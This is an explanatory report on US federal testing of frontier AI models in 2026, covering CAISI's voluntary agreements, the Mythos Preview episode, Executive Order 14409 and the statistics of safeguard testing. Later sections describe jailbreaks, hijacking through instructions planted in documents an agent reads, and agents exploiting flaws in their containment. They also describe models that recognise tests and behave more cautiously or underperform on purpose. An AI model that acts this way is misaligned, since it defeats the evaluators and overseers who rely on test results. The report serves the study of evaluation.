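# Federal testing of frontier AI models in the United States and the lack of a formal process

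## What government testing means and why Washington turned to it in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such models on broad material instead of for a single job, so a model that drafts contracts and repairs software may also be able to plan an attack on a computer network. Often even the developer does not know how well a model can do this until someone tests it. Pre-release testing means checking for such abilities before the developer makes the model widely available.

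AI companies routinely test their own models, but a government tester has no product to sell and may know things that a company does not, such as how foreign states break into networks. By early May 2026, a small unit in the US Commerce Department had agreements to examine unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had carried out 40 evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The companies took part voluntarily, as no federal law required developers to submit models or set consequences for a bad result.

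### What a test can measure

Much of this work is called red-teaming. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, usually by a dedicated team that acts as an adversary would. An important distinction is whether the team is looking for dangerous capabilities or for weak safeguards.

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. Testers might give it the code of a real program, ask it to find a security flaw and write an attack, and check whether the attack works. A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections stop users from misusing that ability. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Testers look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should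 prevent. They may find a narrow jailbreak, which works for a few tasks, or a universal one, which works for most.

A very capable model with good filters will look alarming in a capability test and fine in a safeguard test, so a rule has to specify which result counts. Biden's order used capability, so it covered a model even if users received it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. That choice has a sound basis, since safeguards can fail after release, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with some skill can train the protections away. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, the public never gets the version without safeguards, and a rule based only on capability could hold back products that are reasonably safe in practice.

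In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a May 2026 essay, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, proposed testing three versions of each model: one with no guardrails, one with only the safeguards trained into the model, and one with every protection switched on. The final score would be an average of the three, perhaps a weighted one. Ball also wanted the danger threshold set no lower than the capabilities of the best model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since holding back a model that can do no more than a free one protects nobody. The averaging looks weaker, because good safeguards would offset a dangerous ability in the score, and a universal jailbreak found a week after release would cancel that offset.

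### Seven questions for a formal process

A formal process is testing under written, binding rules. Whoever writes the rules has to answer seven questions:

1. Which models must go through it? The rule can rest on something easy to count, such as the computing power that went into training, or on a measured ability, which is closer to the danger but requires a test before anyone knows whether the rule applies.
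2. Who tests? It could be a civilian agency, an intelligence agency, a private evaluator, or the developer under supervision.
3. With what access? Testers who can only type into the finished product learn less than testers who also get a version without safeguards.
4. Against what standard? Somebody has to say which result is too dangerous, and compared with what.
5. By when must the tester finish?
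6. With what consequence? A bad result might lead to a private warning, a repair, a release to selected customers only, or a ban.
7. With what appeal? A developer that thinks the tester got it wrong needs to know who can overturn the decision and on what grounds.

A company planning a launch depends on testing deadlines and a way to appeal. Without a deadline, even a tester with excellent methods can keep a product off the market by never reaching a decision. Ball had a similar list for officials, which also covered what to do with a model while its release is on hold and who may use it in the meantime. This is a serious matter for a model that finds security flaws, because people who repair software and people who spy through it would both want the model first.

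### The federal bodies involved

No single agency in Washington owns the subject. These are the ones that matter most:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and is the industry's main point of contact in government.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and since *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, its director decides which models have cyber abilities above a classified threshold.
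- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure to defend theirs.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the agencies.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology, including AI.
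- The Treasury Department looks after the stability of the financial system, and therefore worries about what AI-assisted attacks could do to banks.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence.

NIST is not a regulator. BIS has licensing power, but it exists to control exports, not to judge whether a product is safe enough for the American public.

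CAISI has had three names. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in 2025. Then President Donald Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the effects of that change inside NASA. The unit's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job description is nearly word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under that description, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations that concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

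Control of the unit has changed more than its duties. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited the heads of the White House science and cybersecurity offices, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the unit's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

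### The 2023 order and its rescission

Washington had tried a reporting rule before. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly trained models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

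Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests that followed NIST guidance. Before NIST issued that guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run for specific dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. The order also required the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical, biological and infrastructure threats.

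This arrangement settled only some of the seven questions. It was clear which models were covered, and a standard had begun to take shape, but companies only had a duty to report, and there was no pass mark. A company whose model did badly had to tell the government, along with any steps it had taken in response, and could then release the model. Companies had nothing to appeal because the government made no decision about the release.

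Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, through the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) of 20 January, which rescinded 78 earlier presidential actions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this also ended the scheme for the Commerce Department to collect red-team results. Three days later, Trump signed a second order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

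The tone changed as well. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". When Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quoted him as complaining that national security had been used as a disguise for "censorship and regulations". Under the same statement, however, the unit stayed inside NIST and continued testing, so the government still had people who knew how to produce test results even though it had lost its right to demand them.

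### Claude Mythos Preview

The AI company Anthropic changed minds on 7 April 2026 when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that over a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine merely by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line some five million times without flagging it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's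 servers, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

Outside evidence for these claims is fairly strong, though they came from the product's own developer and some people took them for marketing. The maintainers of those three programs had already issued fixes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that its team had used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the NSA was soon using the model to look for security holes in Microsoft's products.

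Anthropic gave the model only to defenders. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It said it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of this class, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and would try those safeguards on a less risky model. Anthropic limited the release because of the capabilities it found in testing, and it ran the tests, set the standard and judged the results itself.

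When Anthropic wanted to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed it, citing security and a concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well. Anthropic denied that it lacked the capacity. Ball, who understood that the company had asked for permission and been refused, called the result "basically a licensing regime" without a basis in law. Officials had not followed a formal deliberative process or cited a specific legal authority. They also had not objected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, although that model came close to Mythos in some respects. Ball guessed that officials thought Mythos was significantly better at finding flaws. They may well have been right, but outsiders, including competitors planning their own releases, could only guess at the officials' reasoning.

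Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, partly blames Washington's lack of preparation on the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey argues that a company with that label is badly placed to tell officials frankly what is coming. In this account, the underlying problem is that the government cannot see new capabilities as they emerge. That explanation is only partly convincing for Mythos, because Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI and says it was in continuing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. At least some officials knew about those abilities but had no settled idea of what to do with the knowledge.

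### The first week of May

The matter quickly reached senior White House staff. On 17 April an official said that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sound him out about the model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Wiles had not usually handled AI policy day to day. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that she was receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen lines of communication.

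By early May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, an idea close to one its officials had mocked a year earlier. On 5 May Politico reported that a 16-page draft executive order was circulating and that it included a pre-release review system for the most capable models. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox Business that the White House was "studying" an order. He said future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and reach the public once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He added that the government and the private sector were taking the same approach to Mythos, which was being "tested left and right" before any wider release.

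Taken literally, the comparison implied much stricter control than CAISI's voluntary agreements provided. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, so the company bears the burden of proof and the government makes the decision. Bailey thought the analogy was a stretch anyway, because the FDA deals with stable, well-understood products, while the behaviour of AI systems can change between testing and deployment. This is a strong objection to the words "proven safe" but a weaker one to testing itself, and if anything it is a reason to keep testing after release.

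Wiles replied on X the same evening that the president and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, and that the government would back innovators over "bureaucracy", as Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Bailey read this as an immediate retreat from Hassett's plan. It was certainly a softening, but the statement about winners did not rule out any particular kind of review, since a government can test every competitor without favoring one. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Hassett's idea had also met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House.

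The argument inside the administration went on for weeks. Bessent privately expressed alarm at the slow pace and felt that a top White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough on Mythos, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On 21 May the White House delayed the executive order again.

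## Testing by agreement: how CAISI examines models and what its results can show

CAISI was already testing models while the White House argued over its executive order. It did so under voluntary agreements with companies, the oldest from August 2024, when Biden was president and CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

### What the agreements give the tester

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The administration did not disclose the terms, so outsiders must infer them from CAISI's official duties and what its testers have evidently been able to do.

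The testers see a model before the public does, while the developer can still change it, and they give the company feedback. They can also get a version that customers can't buy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. Specialists from other agencies take part in pre-release testing through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group that CAISI oversees.

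Under the agreements, CAISI cannot make a company submit a model, delay a launch until testing is finished, order a fix or forbid a sale. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, including its management of the agreements. A later administration could therefore drop the programme without asking Congress. CAISI had a part in restoring two Anthropic models that the government forced off the market in 2026, but another part of the Commerce Department held the power to remove them. CAISI also does not have to publish its findings, so it could tell the company and other agencies that a model did badly without the public ever finding out.

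Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They can learn what the government knows about foreign hackers, an outside check has some value to customers, and a company may talk more freely to a tester that cannot punish it. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June. The arrangement is weakest when a bad result arrives shortly before a launch, because the company then has the most to lose from a delay and is free to launch anyway.

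The government has a little more leverage as a customer. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, on evaluating models during procurement. A company could lose a federal sale because of a bad result, but it could still offer the model to everyone else.

### The halt to public reports

Few of the 40 evaluations that CAISI had reportedly carried out by early May are public. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the unit to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or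 to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to go on testing and to work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd supported the NSA's role and took seriously the risk of theft and sabotage by foreign states. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

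The halt was incomplete. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, which included scores for Mythos Preview, the model that had caused much of the alarm. In October the centre joined two other agencies in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance for developers whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to. The Associated Press nevertheless reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). These accounts are consistent if the restriction mainly covered reviews of American models, and officials allowed a report on a Chinese one and some general advice. No official has publicly given this explanation.

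There is a good case for keeping some results secret. A report that described a working jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and companies might share less if they expected CAISI to publish it. However, the GLM-5.2 report shows that CAISI can publish scores, methods and general weaknesses without explaining how to carry out an attack. When CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its testing was thorough or check a developer's account of its model against CAISI's findings.

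Secrecy also matters more as the testers move closer to the president's staff. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to an account relayed by Reuters. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and regular publication would make it easier to detect whether findings had been altered or muted.

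### The change of name

By 12 October 2026, CAISI had become CAISSI because of Trump's order on what to call AI, which he signed on 29 September (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new name is unrelated to the unit's methods. The order applied to all executive departments and agencies (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), and the NSA's centre for AI security now has "Super Intelligence" in its name too.

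Trump explained the new name in early December by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". The centre still tests the same sort of models as before, although the name might suggest that it tests only "superintelligence", which AI developers typically use to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. All the evaluations described here carry the older name, CAISI.

### One test from access to report

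The GLM-5.2 assessment is the fullest recent account of how CAISI works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI had published a shorter evaluation of another open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May. CAISI tested both models after their release and needed no agreement because it could download them. The steps are probably much the same for an unreleased American model, except that the developer has to provide access.

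Testers must choose which version of a model to examine. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. It reached the American models through commercial cloud services, so it depended on others to serve the right version. In the capability tests, each model kept its trained refusals, even where CAISI had the outer filters turned off. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them. It therefore covered two of the three versions that Dean Ball had proposed testing, but not the third, a model with its trained refusals removed.

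Next, the testers need tasks that resemble the danger. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 possible achievements range from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI also built a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The table gives CAISI's results on these and two well-known public benchmarks, as percentages with their standard errors.

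| Benchmark | Ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
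| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

In the spring, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview but did not object to the public release of GPT-5.5. The two cyber rows give some support for treating the models differently, if officials cared most about attack building. Mythos Preview was far better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The two models did about equally well on the hacking puzzles, where the five-point gap could be due to chance. A rule that set its threshold on CTF-Archive alone would therefore have treated them alike.

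A model that can only write text would do poorly at most of this work, so the testers also give it tools and a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 inside a standard agent program, which lets a model reason, use a tool, look at the result and try again. It set the budget at one million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive and PortBench and half that for SWE-Bench, presumably for each task. All the models had comparable budgets and tools, because otherwise a higher score might only reflect more computing.

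Giving a capable model hacking tools carries risk. The October guidance tells developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security around them. It recommends giving an agent only the access that a task requires, limiting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building ways to stop it quickly. These precautions make a test safer but less like the open internet, where a real attacker would work.

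The testers then attack the safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, first plainly and then using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests either way. CAISI also tried ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the criminal framing, and GLM-5.2 never refused, even over as many as 300 turns. A developer that reported only the results for the malicious requests could have made these safeguards look strong.

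CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. It gave each model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted attacks in them. It chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured the success rate on another. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

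A long reply to a dangerous question is harder to score than a puzzle with one correct answer. CAISI had other AI models judge whether each reply fully complied, and it counted the relevant keywords in each reply. The keyword count was useful because a jailbroken model's reply may offer help but contain nothing of value. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident reply full of mistakes could score as dangerous.

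To compare models overall, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these values to all the results together and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

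On this scale DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, a model some eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. But the formula behind it assumes that, apart from chance, every task ranks the models in the same order, and the cyber results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview suggest that this is not quite true. For a government worried about attacks on banks, the cyber score is therefore more useful than the average.

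Finally, the testers write up what they found. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, and published the results nine days later. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI reported that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It did not say whether the model was safe enough to release, and it had no written standard for deciding that.

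### What 300 failed attacks can prove

If testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and never succeed, the safeguards may still be unreliable, because ones that fail once in every few hundred attempts could easily pass such a test by luck.

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per attempt, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. More generally, the bound after *n* attempts without a success is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

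A rate of 1% sounds reassuring until someone tries repeatedly. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. After 300 attempts the figure is 95%. If testers wanted to be equally confident that an attacker with 100 attempts had no more than a 1% chance overall, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Software can make that many, but a few human experts with a week before the launch cannot.

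Even these figures assume that the 300 attempts were independent. If testers tried 30 jailbreaks on ten questions each, and each jailbreak tended to work on all ten or none, they would have close to 30 independent results rather than 300. The upper bound on the chance that a new method works would then be nearly 10%. At that upper bound, an attacker who tried ten new methods would again have about a 63% chance of finding one that works. Testers therefore learn more from trying many different methods than from repeating a few many times.

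Real attackers may do better than the calculation suggests, because they adapt. Someone who meets a refusal can change the wording, setting or size of the request and drop approaches that fail. Attackers can automate the search and share what works, so a single success may spread to thousands of people who could not have found it themselves. Attackers also have months to search, while pre-release testers may have days. CAISI's hijacking test shows part of this effect. The public attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, and searching for tailored attacks tested the model harder.

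When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also adapt. It can notice and close an account that keeps probing the filters, and fix weaknesses that people report. The developer may close an account before it makes a hundred attempts, so the 63% could be too high for these models, and testing the monitoring matters as much as testing the refusals. An open-weight model has no such protection, because an attacker can run a private copy and remove its refusals altogether. For this reason, CAISI called its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

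By the same arithmetic, it takes far fewer trials to show that a safeguard fails than to show that it works. GLM-5.2 complied with all ten of the exploit-building tasks in the safeguard test. If the ten were a fair sample, the model would comply with at least 74% of such tasks, at the same 95% confidence. Ten trials were therefore enough to show that a safeguard was largely missing, while 300 would not be enough to show that one was reliable. A formal standard based on proof of safety would require far more testing than one based on whether experts can find a serious weakness within a fixed time.

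### Getting a model to show its full ability

Capability tests can make a model look weaker than it is. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not draw out its best performance. This work, called elicitation, involves choosing instructions, tools and settings that suit the model and giving it enough time.

CAISI's reports include small but clear examples of the test setup lowering a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than tell the model how to format its answer. CAISI also says its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' results, probably because of differences in instructions, the surrounding agent program and token budgets. SWE-Bench Verified is a well-known public benchmark, and CAISI's testers are experienced. They would find it harder to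 notice that their setup was lowering a model's score on a new and dangerous task that nobody else had run.

The small test budget may be a larger source of error. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens, so the budget for one hacking puzzle came to a few dollars at most. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could spend thousands of times as much on one valuable target. More computing does not help with every task, but it helps with long searches, and finding a flaw in software often involves one. A test with a fixed budget shows what a model can do for that price. Repeating the test at several budgets would be more informative, because it would show whether the score is still rising at the largest one.

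Trained refusals can also lower a capability score, because a task the model declines is scored the same as one it cannot do. CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters to reduce this problem. The effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was probably small, because the model refused none of the ten sampled tasks. The difference between a model's ordinary version and one without refusals could be greater in biology, where models refuse more often.

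As a precaution, CAISI reproduced GLM-5.2's published scores on two benchmarks before relying on its own setup, and it used the settings that the developer recommended. Developers can also help by showing testers how they get the best results from a model. But a company waiting for permission to launch would gain from a low score, so it would have less reason to help. Voluntary testing has an advantage here because it carries no penalty, whereas a binding process would have to require developers to help testers.

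### Models that recognise a test

AI models learn from text that may include a public benchmark's questions and discussions of the answers, which can inflate their scores. The results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. It was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Prior exposure is only one possible explanation, because the two tests measure different skills and strong models are now bunched near the top of SWE-Bench. But the pattern is a good reason for the government to keep some tests secret, even if it publishes the scores. CAISI has also written on NIST's website about agents that cheat on evaluations, which is another way scores can overstate ability.

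A separate problem arises when a model has never seen the task but can detect that it is being tested. Since 2025, developers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. The clues are often easy to find, such as invented companies, tidy files, a puzzle with a hidden "flag", or a request with an openly stated criminal purpose. A model that detects such clues might refuse more firmly than it would with a real customer. It might also perform below its ability on a dangerous task, if something in its training had favoured that.

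Extra caution during testing makes a model's safeguards look stronger than they are, and deliberate underperformance makes the model look less capable than it is. A high capability score is still good evidence, because a model cannot fake a working browser attack. Low capability scores and spotless behaviour, the results that would support a release, are harder to trust.

The GLM-5.2 findings show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. The model refused requests with an openly malicious purpose but accepted similar work without one. CAISI attributed the difference to the malicious framing, and the simplest explanation is indeed that training taught the model to react to criminal language. But a model that treated such language as a sign of a test would behave the same way. To distinguish the two, testers would need harmful requests that look like ordinary customer traffic, and some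 view of the model's reasoning.

More realistic tests would help, though they conflict with the October guidance on containment. A sealed network with imitation websites gives an agent more clues that it is being tested, but an agent with a live connection can do real damage. Testers can reduce the conflict by copying real systems in detail or by replaying tasks from actual use. They can also check whether a model behaves differently when they add or remove the obvious clues. The developer can compare how the model behaves in the tests and with ordinary users, which requires an arrangement that continues after release.

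## Executive Order 14409: a voluntary review with a classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was his administration's first formal plan for testing models before release. Most of it concerns the government's own computer defences. Only section 3, about a page long, deals with frontier models. It directs several agencies to set up a voluntary review and to use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify.

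### The draft that Trump dropped

The order nearly came out twelve days earlier. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and did not want to risk America's lead over China.

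Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks, a former White House AI "czar" who still advised the president, reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing scheme. Politico gave a more trivial explanation, relayed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary scheme, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

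WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had also told officials that models were growing more powerful and that the White House could not delay action indefinitely. Trump approved a new version after a meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined remotely. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed it privately that day.

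Gizmodo published the full text of the leaked May draft, which is nearly identical to the signed order. The order reduces the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The only other notable change BGR found is that the director of NIST now takes part through the Commerce Secretary. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says the clause against licensing was added in June, but the May draft already contains it word for word. Sacks pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), so he may have secured it before the May draft.

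People disagreed about how much the shorter period mattered. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Dean Ball thought it was a very small concession. Bessent, testifying in the Senate the day after the signing, disputed that anyone had scaled the order back, according to FedScoop (2026). Sacks has the better argument about the length of the review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that six models came out within one recent three-month period, so a 90-day review could have lasted until a model was nearly out of date. But Sacks had objected to more than the length, and the rest of the review changed very little.

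### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and the White House later said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

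The Treasury's large role in the order puzzled people in the industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that it may reflect Bessent's influence on AI policy after Mythos. Matthew Ferren suggests that the Treasury may be one of the few places with staff to spare after deep cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce, in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries from the Council on Foreign Relations.

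Clause 3(a) orders the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, including tests of models' abilities in cyber operations and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Defense Department. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a role in designing the process but is not listed among those consulted on this decision.

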